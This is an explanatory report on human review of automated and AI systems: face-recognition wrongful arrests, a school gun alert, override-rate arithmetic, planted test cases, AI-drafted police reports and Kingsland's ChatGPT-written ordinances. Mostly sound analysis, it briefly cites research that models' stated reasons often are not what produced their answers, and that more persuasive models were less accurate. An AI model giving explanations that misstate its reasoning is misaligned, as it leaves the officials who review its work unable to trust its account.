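The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) alleges that the investigating officer treated one name in a list of possible matches as a near-certain identification, ignored a report that the suspect was a regular customer, and left evidence in Dillon's favour out of his warrant application. No court has yet decided whether these allegations are true.

CBS News counts more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to facial recognition in the United States in recent years. Some led to long periods in jail. Jalil Richardson says in Action News Jax's *Charlotte father of 10 says Jacksonville police AI misidentification cost him his freedom* that he spent nearly three months in jail for a car theft that investigators later concluded he did not commit. Payne (2026) investigated a Jacksonville case in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his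 freedom* and found that the justice system had failed an innocent person at nearly every step.

The known cases of wrongful arrest after searches of stored photographs help explain why London can report no arrests from false live alerts. Officers responding to a live alert can check a person's identity on the street before they arrest anyone, whereas police who have searched stored photographs may first meet the suspect when they come to arrest him. The cases can't show how often these searches lead to wrongful arrests, since nobody has a full count of searches or mistakes.

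### Why several checks can amount to one

Suppose three people check the ten false alerts from the first example in turn, and each would catch 80% of them if they checked independently. The first person leaves two. If the other two also check independently, an average of 0.08 remain, or about one false alert in 12 days of scanning. The table shows what happens if the later checkers sometimes accept the earlier answer without looking.

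| How often later checkers accept the earlier answer | False alerts left after two checks | After three checks |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.4 | 0.08 |
| Half the time | 1.2 | 0.72 |
| Three times in four | 1.6 | 1.28 |
| Always | 2 | 2 |

Even diligent people can be influenced in this way. In an experiment by Howard and colleagues (2020), volunteers comparing pairs of faces shifted their judgments towards an earlier answer when they saw one. This resembles the automation bias that researchers have found in other kinds of review.

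Even the first row of the table is optimistic, because false matches that get past one careful person tend to involve people who really look alike. A second person who compares the same two photographs is likely to make the same mistake, even without knowing the first person's answer.

The same problem makes a line-up much weaker evidence when software has chosen the suspect. Normally, police suspect someone for a reason other than his face, such as his car. If he is innocent, there is no particular reason he would look more like the culprit than the others in the line-up. But when software chooses an innocent person, it does so because he looks like the culprit, and a witness with a good memory may pick him for the same reason.

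Suppose there is a 20% chance that the suspect is guilty, and that the witness would pick the real culprit 60% of the time. If she would pick an ordinary innocent suspect 5% of the time, her choice raises the chance that he is guilty to

(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 75%

If the software has found a lookalike whom she would pick 40% of the time, the 0.05 becomes 0.4 and the answer is only 27%. The witness behaves the same way in both cases, and a jury might find her equally convincing.

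Officers may also start to doubt good evidence because it conflicts with the match. Futurism reports that a face-matching system at a casino in Reno, Nevada, flagged Jason Killinger as a "100 percent match" for another man, and a police officer arrested him. According to his lawsuit, he had shown the officer valid identification. A high score from face-matching software is not evidence that a driving licence is fake.

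### A cancelled gun alert in Baltimore County

Police can also arrive after a reviewer has correctly rejected an alert, as happened on 20 October 2025 outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. Software that looks for guns in school camera footage flagged a 16-year-old student who had been holding a packet of crisps. The school system's safety staff reviewed the alert, found no weapon and cancelled it.

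The principal did not realise that the alert had been cancelled and contacted the school's police officer, who called the local precinct. Officers arrived with guns drawn, made the student kneel, and handcuffed and searched him. The county police said their officers had responded appropriately to the information they had. Omnilert, which supplies the software, said the system had worked as intended, since its purpose was to get a person to check a possible threat quickly.

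Both statements may be fair, but together they show that nobody had made sure the reviewers' decision would stop the response. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the reviewers knew enough but lacked causal power. The later callers added no evidence, and they passed on the report of a possible gun without mentioning the reviewers' decision.

A school could hold every alert until a reviewer confirms it, but this would be dangerous if the gun were real and the reviewer were away from the screen. It could instead give reviewers a short time, such as 30 seconds, to cancel an alert before it goes to anyone else. If a reviewer cancelled it after that, the system could notify everyone who had received the alert and require them to acknowledge the cancellation. Callers could also be required to tell the police dispatcher whether a person had seen a weapon.

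### Requiring independent evidence

The most direct remedy for mistaken face matches is to require evidence that does not depend on the person's appearance. For example, phone records might place a suspect near the crime, or a payment card might link him to it. Such evidence can also clear people. Osorio showed that he had not been at the bank, and the detective could have asked him where he had been before deciding to arrest him.

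Under this remedy, police may have to leave a crime unsolved, or wait while a dangerous suspect stays free, if a blurred image is the only evidence. Officers can also find weak corroboration for almost any candidate, such as living in the same city as the culprit. A useful rule would therefore define what counts as corroboration and require detectives to look for evidence against the match as well as for it.

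Written policies have often failed to stop officers from treating a match as more than a lead. According to Osorio's complaint, Florence's police policy already treated matches only as leads. Guariglia (2025), in *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*, summarises a Washington Post investigation that found officers routinely ignored such rules and arrested the software's most likely match. Guariglia's organisation, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, wants to ban police use of the technology, but the pattern is consistent with the lawsuits in Kentucky and Florida.

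A judge reviewing a warrant application could enforce the rule before an arrest, but only if the police disclose how they found the suspect. Meredith saw "good reason" to think that no judge would have issued the warrant if Kilmer had "painted a full picture" of how he reached his conclusion. Criminal Legal News warns that police may leave AI out of their reports and write only that officers identified a suspect vehicle after reviewing footage. Warrant applications could be required to include the original image, the suspect's place in the list of candidates and the evidence from other sources. A New Jersey legislative committee has advanced a bill to limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants.

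### Requiring two people to verify a match

Under Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act, an organisation that uses AI to identify people remotely may not act on a match until at least two people have separately verified and confirmed it.

Having two people check a match can greatly reduce errors if their mistakes are independent. White and colleagues (2014) found that passport officers who compared a photograph with the person in front of them accepted the wrong person 14% of the time. Two officers who made such mistakes independently would both accept the wrong person about 2% of the time, but the figure could be as high as 14% if the same resemblance misled them both.

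The Act's introductory text says that one of the two verifiers may be the person who operates the system, and that it can be enough for the system to log both verifications automatically. The article does not explicitly require the first person's answer to be hidden from the second. A police force could make the requirement much more useful by hiding that answer and mixing in pairs of photographs that it knows show different people, so that verifiers do not get used to confirming every match.

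The requirement may not apply to police at all. EU or national lawmakers who consider two verifiers disproportionate can exempt law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum authorities. The requirement also does not take effect until December 2027, because the rules for high-risk systems were postponed.

For searches of stored photographs, Article 26(10) of the Act comes closer to requiring corroboration. It forbids police to rely solely on the search's output for a decision that harms someone legally. But if a second officer's opinion of the same photographs counted as something more, police could meet the rule without looking for new evidence. Two careful officers might agree that Dillon looked like the man in the footage without either of them checking whether he was 300 miles away.

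## How to measure whether reviewers catch errors

A police force could count how often its second officer rejects a face match that the first accepted, and a council can count how often its officials depart from the software's proposal. These counts are easy to collect because a computer only has to store both answers, but they don't show whether the people who disagreed were right.

### How a healthy override rate can hide damage

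Suppose a city's software proposes 10,000 refusals of housing benefit, and 2% of them are wrong. A reviewer corrects half of the wrong refusals. She also overturns 3% of the right ones, so the city pays people who don't qualify.

| | Reviewer overrides | Reviewer accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal is wrong | 100 | 100 |
| Refusal is right | 294 | 9,506 |

The reviewer makes the city's decisions less accurate, even though overriding 3.9% of the software's proposals makes her look attentive. The software alone would have been right in 98.0% of cases, compared with 96.1% (9,606 cases) when she reviews its proposals.

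To find the break-even point, let p be the share of outputs that are wrong, h the share of wrong outputs she corrects, and f the share of right outputs she overturns. She fixes hp of all outputs and spoils f(1 − p), so review raises accuracy only if

hp > f(1 − p)

In the example, she corrects 1.0% of all outputs and makes 2.94% wrong. Dividing both sides of the condition by fp shows that h/f must exceed (1 − p)/p, which is 49 when 2% of outputs are wrong. She would have to be more than 49 times as likely to override a wrong refusal as a right one, but she is only about 17 times as likely. She would raise accuracy if the software were wrong more than about 5.7% of the time. If an upgrade then brought the error rate below that level, she would lower accuracy even though her work hadn't changed.

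The override rate is more informative when a city knows the software's error rate. If the software makes 200 wrong refusals, at most 200 overrides can be right, so a reviewer who makes more than 400 overrides must lower accuracy. Even a reviewer who corrected all 200 errors would produce a net gain of only six correct decisions if she made 394 overrides, because the other 194 would be wrong. An override rate below 2% would prove that some errors got through, but not how many. Without the error rate, a low override rate such as Poland's is hard to interpret.

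Baum and Laux argue that someone who watches and deliberately lets a correct output through is not idle, since she would have stopped a wrong one. In the override log, she looks the same as a colleague who accepts everything.

Accuracy also gives both kinds of mistake equal weight. If L is the harm from a wrong refusal that stands and M is the harm from a wrong payment, review reduces harm when hpL > f(1 − p)M. The routing threshold uses the same comparison but adds the cost of the review. In the example, L has to be more than 2.94 times M. If a wrong refusal does ten times as much harm as a wrong payment, the software alone causes 200 × 10 = 2,000 units of harm. With the reviewer, the total falls by about a third, to 100 × 10 + 294 = 1,294, even though she makes the city's decisions less accurate overall.

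### Skill and readiness to object

The four cells in the table have names in signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals. Correcting a wrong output is a hit, and accepting one is a miss. Overturning a right output is a false alarm, and accepting one is a correct rejection, because the reviewer has correctly rejected the idea that the output is wrong. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to oversight, with inaccurate and unfair outputs as the signals a person has to detect.

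The theory separates two things that an override rate mixes together. Each file leaves the reviewer with some degree of suspicion, and wrong outputs look more suspicious on average, but the two groups overlap. Sensitivity is the distance between their averages. The threshold is how suspicious she must be before she objects. If suspicion follows a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, then

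sensitivity = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

where z turns a rate into a number of standard deviations. For the reviewer in the example, this is z(0.50) − z(0.03) = 0 + 1.88 = 1.88. The next table keeps her sensitivity fixed and moves only her threshold, measured in standard deviations above the average right output. The last column counts ten units of harm for each wrong refusal left standing and one for each wrong payment.

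| Threshold | Wrong refusals corrected | Right refusals overturned | Accuracy | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (objects readily) | 162 | 1,555 | 84.1% | 1,935 |
| 1.88 (the example) | 100 | 294 | 96.1% | 1,294 |
| 3.0 (seldom objects) | 26 | 13 | 98.1% | 1,753 |
| No review | 0 | 0 | 98.0% | 2,000 |

To maximise accuracy, the reviewer should hardly ever object, and even then she barely improves it, but to reduce harm she should object far more often. Telling staff to be more critical will probably lower their threshold for objecting and lead to more overrides, but it won't improve their judgment. Improving sensitivity takes better information, more time or more skill.

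Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They describe three ways to reduce harm, each more demanding than the last: taking over when the system fails, detecting its errors, and relying on it appropriately enough that person and machine together do better than either alone. The reviewer in the example detects errors but does not achieve the third on accuracy.

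### Why people miss rare errors

When software is right 98% of the time, reviewers have few errors to find, and people are bad at finding rare things. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, in which people searched pictures for a target. Participants missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

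Experts also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of an American hospital over nine months. The 14 radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. Six of them later read all 100 scans in a laboratory session, where half showed cancer, and missed 12%. At least one of the six found each of the 15 cancers that the hospital had missed, and seven were found by all six, so most of the missed tumours were visible. The laboratory differed from the clinic in other ways, but the radiologists presumably had more reason to be careful in the clinic, where they thought they were reading scans of real patients.

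When targets are rare, people seem to need more evidence before reporting one, while their sensitivity (their ability to tell targets from non-targets) changes less. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that the threshold for reporting a target rose by 1.8 standard deviations when targets were rare, but sensitivity did not reliably change. Smaller studies found larger shifts in the threshold, a sign of publication bias, so the true shift may be smaller.

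On this account, a reviewer who seldom objects is behaving sensibly if all mistakes matter equally. Seldom objecting becomes a problem when missing an error does much more harm than raising a false alarm, as with an overlooked tumour or a wrongful eviction.

A rival explanation is that reviewers miss rare errors because their minds wander. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 60 people searching for rare or common targets. If lapses of attention are the main cause, shorter shifts may help more than telling people to object sooner.

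Adding reviewers doesn't always help, because they may all have the same high threshold for flagging an error. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), pooling several people's judgments of an image reduced most kinds of error. But when only 10% of images contained the target, pooling increased misses. If each person misses a target 60% of the time, a majority vote of three people judging independently will miss it 65% of the time, and a majority vote of seven will miss it 71% of the time.

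It is uncertain how much of this applies to casework, because searching a picture is different from reading a benefit file. But reviewers of written work also miss many errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that Biro and colleagues planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients, and the doctors who reviewed them caught only about a quarter to a third.

### Test images in airport baggage

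Airports have the same problem in an extreme form, since most screeners will never see a real bomb. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, which adds a stored X-ray picture of a weapon or bomb to the image of a passenger's real bag. The screener responds as usual and then learns that the threat was a test. The system records the share of test images each screener detects. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports must retrain and pass a test before they return to work if their share falls below a minimum.

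Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, report a hit rate of 88% at one European airport, where software tests screeners by adding weapons to X-ray images. They also had 51 screeners rate 600 of these test images. About 34% contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% for weapons added to loose items in a tray, but only 8% for those added to a bag. Screeners may learn to spot the fakes, in which case the hit rate would overstate how well they detect real weapons. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a miss rate as high as 95% among baggage screeners. The two figures come from different tests, so the gap between them doesn't measure the overstatement, but it is a good reason not to rely on one kind of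 test.

An airport also needs to know how often its screeners stop harmless bags, because a screener who stopped every bag would have a perfect hit rate on the test images.

Test images may improve detection as well as measure it. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students look for two rare letters and added test trials, 80% of which contained one of the two. Detection of that letter rose from 70.5% to 78.9%, with no increase in false alarms. People had learned to look for what the tests contained. Detection of the other letter rose by only three points, which could be chance, and in an earlier experiment, detection of a letter that never appeared in the test trials did not improve.

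The evidence from medicine is less encouraging. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image.

### Planting known cases in an office queue

A city can measure h most directly by doing what the airports do and slipping files with known answers into its reviewers' queue. If reviewers catch 25 of 50 planted errors, their true catch rate is probably between 36% and 64%. At ten minutes a file, the reviews take a little over eight hours, plus the time needed to prepare the files. Evans and colleagues had to invent names and patient numbers, attach plausible histories and keep the cases out of official records. A benefits office would also have to make sure that no letter went out.

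Measuring f this way is harder because small differences in f matter so much. If reviewers overturn 3 of 100 planted right answers, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.6% to 8.5%. In the example, review raises accuracy if f is below about 1% and lowers it if f is higher, so 100 cases are too few to show whether review helps.

Planted cases can also mislead, and more so in an office than at an airport, because a careful official might phone the tenant and an invented tenant can't answer. The test would then measure how well officials read files but not how well they investigate. Closed cases in which the city already knows the truth work better, provided that any official who asks can see notes of the phone call. The test set also needs several kinds of error, including some the city has only recently discovered, or reviewers will get good at finding only the familiar kinds. If the city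 plants too many errors, reviewers will do better than they normally would, because errors will no longer be rare.

Caruso and colleagues found that telling people after every case whether they were right made them more reluctant to report rare targets, probably because nearly every message confirmed that there was no target. Telling reviewers about the planted errors they missed is more promising, because each message reminds them that errors exist.

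### Deciding a sample again

In a blind second decision, another official decides the case without seeing the software's answer or the first reviewer's. The city can use this to tell whether review helps overall without estimating h or f. When there are only two possible answers, review helps if more than half of the overrides were right. In the example, re-deciding 100 of the 394 overrides would take about 17 hours and show that about 25 were right, far fewer than half.

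Finding misses this way takes much more time. Of the 9,606 proposals the reviewer accepted, 100 were wrong, so a second official who re-decided 300 of them would spend 50 hours and find about three errors. A city could therefore use second decisions to check overrides, and use planted cases to measure misses.

Second decisions can mislead when both officials make the same mistake, or when the first was right and the second wrong. Sometimes there is no single right answer. Yorke's example is a question to the prime minister about the financial crisis at a refuge for women facing violence. Human coders and five of the eight software configurations filed it under law and crime, while the other three configurations filed it under social welfare. Both labels capture part of the question. Whether two people live as a couple can be just as arguable.

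Scoring reviewers only on cases where the assessors agree makes them look more accurate than they are. When Yorke kept only the questions on which all eight configurations agreed, the software's measured accuracy rose from 69.6% to 79.0%, though no labels had changed. A city could instead measure how often two experienced officials agree, and treat that rate as the most it can expect from a reviewer. For arguable cases, assessors can judge whether the reviewer considered the relevant facts and reached an answer that a reasonable official could defend.

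It is also hard to measure whether reviewers catch unfair outputs, because each decision may look defensible even when the overall pattern is unfair. The city has to compare overrides across groups of residents, since reviewing single files won't reveal the pattern.

### Waiting to see what happened

Later events can reveal errors that every official missed. A cancer may appear after a clear scan, or a tribunal may restore a benefit. The data often exist already, so the main difficulties are linking the records and waiting for outcomes, which can take years to appear.

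A city learns the outcomes for only some people. Suppose a reviewer corrects 100 wrong refusals and misses another 100, but only 20 of the tenants whose refusals stood appeal and win. She appears to have caught 83% of errors instead of 50%, because the city doesn't count the 80 errors that were never overturned. Researchers had the same problem when they assessed bail judges' departures from risk scores. To find uncounted errors, a city could fully investigate a random sample of refusals, whether or not anyone complained.

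Hindsight inflates the count of missed errors. Evans and colleagues cite estimates that between 10% and 35% of cancers had been missed on an earlier scan, depending on whether the person looking back knew that a cancer had later appeared. Assessors should therefore see the old file as the reviewer saw it, mixed with files that turned out well.

### Times and reasons in the log

Time per case is easy to record and can reveal reviews as short as those reported at Cigna. A long time doesn't prove that the review was careful, because an official may leave a file open while doing something else. If managers set a minimum time, staff can wait before clicking. A short time may also mean that an expert recognised an easy case. It is more useful to compare how long the same reviewer spends on easy files and on files with planted errors. If the times are the same, the reviewer may not be noticing the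 errors.

A good record of each case contains the software's answer and version, the reviewer's own first view, the evidence she opened, the final decision and a brief reason. It should also keep any changes to the facts entered, to reveal workarounds like those of the Polish clerks. These records can show a city what to fix. For example, if 40 of its overrides concern brothers who share a flat, the software needs a better rule about siblings. But writing reasons for every case takes time, and people under pressure will paste in stock phrases.

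A log cannot establish that a decision was correct. Chaturvedi and colleagues point out that a language model's log shows how the system produced an output, but not whether the output was true.

### What public bodies publish about their reviewers

Public bodies mostly publish figures on how often people agree or disagree with automated systems. Allegheny County has published override rates, Queensland the number of images its reviewers rejected, and Utah how often doctors agreed with an AI. Texas goes further by reporting how often two human scorers give the same mark, which tests their consistency. Michigan's re-examination of its fraud findings came closest to measuring errors that remained after human involvement, but it took place only after those errors had caused harm. Becker and colleagues note that airport performance data from test images are classified.

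Official guidance calls for testing but doesn't settle what to report about reviewers. Yorke analysed 37 British and EU documents and found that they leave important choices of measure and threshold to suppliers and public bodies. One British testing framework gives an example in which reviewers must judge more than 80% of sampled outputs acceptable. This test uses reviewers' judgments to assess the software, so it works only if they notice bad outputs. The framework also recommends testing whether non-technical users can spot invented facts, bias and off-topic answers.

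Regulators have reason to ask for more proof that reviewers catch errors. In a draft impact assessment, the ICO (2026) cites evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently. Planners also have to guess how often reviewers correct errors, although agencies could measure this. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of America's main food-benefit programme, assumes that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors the software flags, then tries 60% and 100%.

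A city could publish its reviewers' catch rate, their false override rate and the number of cases used to calculate each, while keeping its test files private. Some secrecy may be justified, because a list of the errors that reviewers miss would help people cheat.

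## Reviewing text and recommendations written by AI

An office can test its reviewers with planted errors if it knows which answers are wrong, but this is harder with written analysis. Suppose software condenses 60 pages of letters and notes about the housing-benefit tenant into a one-page summary. According to the summary, a man gets post at her address, a neighbour has seen him there in the mornings, and she has declared no partner. Even if all of this is true, the summary would mislead an official if it left out her letter explaining that the man is her brother.

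General-purpose AI, built on large language models, can attempt almost any text task described in plain language. It now writes police reports, council papers, policies and summaries like this one. People still sign them, but checking a page of prose is a different job from accepting or rejecting a score.

### Why a full check can mean redoing the work

Relins and Birks (2026) argue in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* that public bodies have carried human review over to AI from an older kind of software, which it suited better. Their main example is policing.

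To build a narrow tool, such as one that scores the risk of reoffending, developers have to define the task, collect examples with known answers and count the errors. The reviewer gets a single number with a known error rate and doesn't need to check how the software calculated it. Her job is to add information the software didn't have, as Allegheny County's screeners do when they consider a family's score alongside the caller's allegation.

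People can use a general-purpose model without that preparation. Nobody has to define a correct summary before asking for one, and there are many good ways to summarise the same file. A summary can also fail without containing a false statement, because it leaves something out or gives too much weight to a detail. The model also now reads the evidence and works out what it means, which used to be the reviewer's job.

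To find a mistake in that analysis, she has to know the right analysis already, in which case she didn't need the software, or work it out herself, which takes the time the software was supposed to save. Relins and Birks conclude that an agency can have full review or full time savings, but not both.

Relins and Birks also think the text itself makes errors harder to see. Models write fluently whether or not they are right, and research the pair cite found that the reasons a model gives for an answer often aren't what produced it. Bias is also harder to measure in prose. If a model describes one ethnic group as "aggressive" where it would call another "distressed", there is no error rate to compare. Relins and Birks also cite experiments with nearly 77,000 people in which changes that made models more persuasive made them less accurate. Those experiments concerned political persuasion, so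 they are weaker evidence about case summaries.

The time saved after a full check depends on how much of the original work is reading and how much is writing. Suppose an official needs 60 minutes to read the tenant's file and 30 to write it up.

| Way of working | Minutes | Time saved | What the official can catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official reads and writes | 90 | n/a | n/a |
| AI writes, official reads the whole file and edits | 70 | 22% | False statements and omissions |
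| AI writes, official checks the source of each of 20 statements | 15 | 83% | False statements |
| AI writes, official reads only the summary | 3 | 97% | Statements that look odd |

The official who still reads everything saves 20 minutes because she has less to write. Saving time therefore conflicts with full review most in work that is nearly all reading and judgment, and only mildly in work that is mostly typing. Relins and Birks call it incoherent to promise both benefits, which is a fair criticism of a supplier that promises a 97% time saving but too strong if the promised saving is 22%.

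In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), a small medical study, three physicians reviewed AI-drafted reports on 24 cases. They rated the drafts about as highly as their own writing, but reviewing took no less time because they still had to verify everything.

Claims of much larger time savings often leave out the time spent checking. *Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency in Regulatory Writing* (2025) reports that software drafted summaries for an application to test a new drug in 3.7 hours, compared with an estimated 100 hours by hand, but the 3.7 hours covers only the first draft. Human authors skim too. The source documents ran to 18,870 pages, so a person with 100 hours would have had about 19 seconds per page. A fair test therefore compares a checked AI draft with what a person would actually have produced, rather than with a perfect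 analysis.

### How a routine summary reaches a serious decision

Relins and Birks object to the common policy of asking for close review only when the stakes are high, because a document's stakes change as it moves around an organisation. For example, an officer may use AI to summarise an incident as routine paperwork. A supervisor may then read the summary when deciding whether to escalate a concern about a child's safety, although nobody reviewed it with that decision in mind.

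The same could happen to the tenant. An official who decides from the summary has full authority and may think hard about the case, but she never sees the letter about the brother. The draft British criteria include whether a reviewer took the information behind a decision into account, but she cannot tell from a summary that some of it is missing. An agency could reduce this risk by labelling AI summaries and requiring anyone who decides against a resident to open the documents the resident sent.

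Relins and Birks suggest it would be reasonable to treat all policing as high-stakes. This would avoid arguments about which tasks qualify, but shift rotas would be subject to the same rules as child-protection referrals.

### The proposed pause in policing

Relins and Birks want police to pause operational use of general-purpose AI until researchers have methods for evaluating it in particular police tasks and enough results to show how it behaves in them. An independent regulator would decide when the evidence was sufficient and could suspend permission after a model changed. They also say police should prefer a narrow tool where one could do the job. They want the evidence first because organisations find it hard to give up software once staff depend on it and managers have promised savings.

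Some of the missing evidence can only come from use. Tests on old case files can measure how often summaries omit important facts, but not how carefully a tired officer reads them. So a pause would need an exception for trials. For example, officers could write their reports as usual while the software drafted its own version from the same recordings, and researchers could compare the two before any AI draft entered a case file.

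Relins and Birks present an argument but no new measurements. How strongly their argument supports a pause depends on whether less demanding checks would be adequate.

### Checks that cost less than redoing the analysis

Reviewers can find invented facts quickly if each statement links to its source. *OmniEye* (2026) describes a system for police body cameras whose reports cite the footage they are based on. An optional second pass compares the draft transcript with the audio, and its rules forbid inventing dialogue or guessing at unclear words. An officer can then check a statement by watching a few seconds of video instead of an hour. But links don't help with the missing letter, because no statement in the summary links to it. A list of the documents the summary did not cite would help more, and an official could scan it in a minute.

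Narrowing the task also helps. Yorke's test with parliamentary questions used a general-purpose model, but every output was one of 21 topics, so Yorke could count the errors. A city could similarly have a model extract dates and sums from benefit files. Relins and Birks would still class this as general-purpose AI, because the model inside is the same and an update can change it. They are right that a city would have to repeat its tests after each update. But their objection that nobody can measure accuracy applies to open-ended text, and is much weaker when the answers come from a fixed list. It still holds for requests such as "summarise the risks to this child", where a fixed list could leave out the unusual detail that matters most.

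An agency can also redo a random sample in full to estimate the error rate for the rest. If officials redo 50 summaries and find no serious errors, the agency can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 6%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 summaries with no serious errors, or 450 hours of work at 90 minutes each. Sampling suits large numbers of similar documents in which one error does modest harm. It doesn't protect a child whose file was not in the sample, and a small agency may never have 300 comparable files.

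Redoing the work is also a poor check when the person is worse at it than the machine. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) describes a study in *Science* that compared Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, with generalist physicians on simulated cases. Both asked questions and ordered tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI was right 83% of the time, and physicians with reference materials were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

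Suppose a physician rechecked the hard cases and correctly diagnosed 36% of those the AI had missed. If she changed only those diagnoses, accuracy would rise from 83% to about 89%. But she wouldn't know which ones to change, and if she substituted her own diagnosis every time, accuracy would fall to 36%. In tasks like this, a health service would learn more by testing the system on cases with known answers than by having a weaker diagnostician approve each result.

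The simulation leaves out part of a doctor's work, such as dealing with patients who forget to mention a medicine or refuse a treatment. The result also doesn't apply to the tenant's file or a police report, where the person checking may know or be able to find out facts that no record contains.

### ChatGPT in Kingsland's city hall

Lee Spell, the city manager of Kingsland, Georgia, a city of about 20,000 people, often does work that would otherwise go to a lawyer, grant writer or press officer. When the reporter Steven Hsieh asked more than 120 local governments for the chatbot transcripts used in making their laws, Spell sent his ChatGPT history of 1,974 sessions from November 2023 to September 2026.

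Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026), Hsieh's account of the records, describes how Spell prepared rules for data centres in December 2025. He found regulations that another Georgia county had proposed and told ChatGPT to rewrite them for Kingsland, and it produced a draft in under a minute. Less than three months later, the council passed the ordinance 3–0, and one member praised whoever had put it together. ChatGPT had written and edited most of it, including the water and noise standards.

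Spell told Hsieh that every ordinance receives human review, and that the city uses ChatGPT's text as written if it needs no editing. According to the AI Governance Institute's *ChatGPT Wrote Kingsland's Laws. No One Was Told* (2026), which summarises the investigation, some sessions lasted as little as three minutes before the text went onto the council's agenda. ChatGPT produced an anti-discrimination policy from one prompt, and the city passed it four days later with only the contact details changed. Nobody told the council before its votes that AI had written the text, and Kingsland has no documented policy on using AI.

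The length of a session is weak evidence of how carefully Spell reviewed the text, because he could have read it after closing the chat. The mistakes in the data-centre ordinance are better evidence. Downing (2026), in *Georgia city manager used ChatGPT to draft a data center ordinance*, reports that the ordinance included a zoning district the city apparently doesn't have. The city's water superintendent didn't recognise one of the water fees and called another a mistake. Wilkins (2026), in *City Manager Prompts ChatGPT*, adds that Spell had not held a public hearing that state law required, which might have exposed such problems. The council later rescinded the ordinance.

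Kingsland could have caught its mistakes without redoing the drafting, so it did not face the dilemma that Relins and Birks describe. A few minutes with the city's zoning code would have been enough to find the missing zoning district, and the superintendent could have checked the fees. Officials can also make these mistakes when they copy another place's rules by hand, but ChatGPT made the copying much faster and produced a draft that looked ready for a vote.

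The AI Governance Institute recommends that a reviewer record at least one edit, comment or sign-off before an organisation approves an AI-written document. A trivial edit would meet that standard. Naming who checks each part would be more useful, so that the water superintendent signs off on the fees and a planner on the zoning districts. The City of San Jose's *San Jose Generative AI Guidelines* direct staff to cite and record their use of AI. Such a record would have alerted Kingsland's council to the use of AI, but it wouldn't have shown whether anyone had checked the facts.

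Much of what city staff do with chatbots is less worrying. OPB's *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work* (2025) describes logs from Bellingham and Everett, Washington, where staff mostly used chatbots for tasks like debugging code, formatting spreadsheets and softening the tone of emails.

AI has written local laws outside Kingsland too. Jeantet and Savarese (2023), in *Brazilian city enacts an ordinance secretly written by a surprising new staffer*, report that a councillor in Porto Alegre presented ChatGPT's text without changing a word or telling his colleagues, who passed it. The ordinance had a single aim, to stop the city charging residents for stolen water meters, and his colleagues could judge that without knowing who wrote it. A long schedule of fees would have been harder to judge. In September 2026, commissioners in Fulton County, Georgia, argued about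 AI-drafted items on their agenda, according to WSB-TV's *Use of AI in legislation puts county commission at odds* (2026).

### How Draft One writes a police report

Draft One, made by the police-equipment company Axon, drafts police reports from body-camera recordings. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which investigated it in 2025, says the software uses a version of ChatGPT and works only from what people said, not from the video. It leaves gaps in square brackets where officers add details missing from the recording, such as what they saw. Departments can also have it insert obvious errors that an officer reading the draft should notice and remove.

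Leaving gaps for officers to fill is a sensible division of work because officers supply what only they know. But an officer can fill every gap without reading the sentences in between. The inserted errors test whether officers read those sentences, much as airports test their screeners with images of weapons. They have a similar weakness, because an absurd sentence is easier to spot than a plausible one. Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* (2026) describes a case in Heber City, Utah, where report-writing software picked up a film playing in the background, *The Princess and the Frog*, and wrote that an officer had turned into a frog. Any reader would catch that, but many might not notice if the software attributed one brother's words to the other.

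Officers also forget what people said. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) warns that transcription tools still make mistakes that can change the meaning of a sentence, and that their accuracy can depend on a speaker's accent or distress. An officer who doesn't remember the whole conversation would have to spend a long time listening to the recording again to correct these mistakes. Hertfordshire's police in England tried such a tool on calls and used it for summaries and draft reports, but have since stopped.

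### Do AI drafts save officers time?

Axon claims that Draft One halves the time to write a report, according to Daily Press' *Police departments weigh using AI to write drafts of officers’ reports* (2026). A sergeant in Heber City says AI saves him six to eight hours a week.

Measured results are less favourable. Ian Adams, a criminologist and former police officer, studied police in Manchester, New Hampshire, where only some officers had Draft One. He used time stamps to measure how long officers took from starting a report to filing it. He and his colleagues found that AI did not make report writing faster, in a paper cited by *From Weapons to Events* (2026). Police in Anchorage, Alaska, also found no time savings in a three-month trial and decided not to keep the software, as Techdirt's *Anchorage Police Department* (2025) reports.

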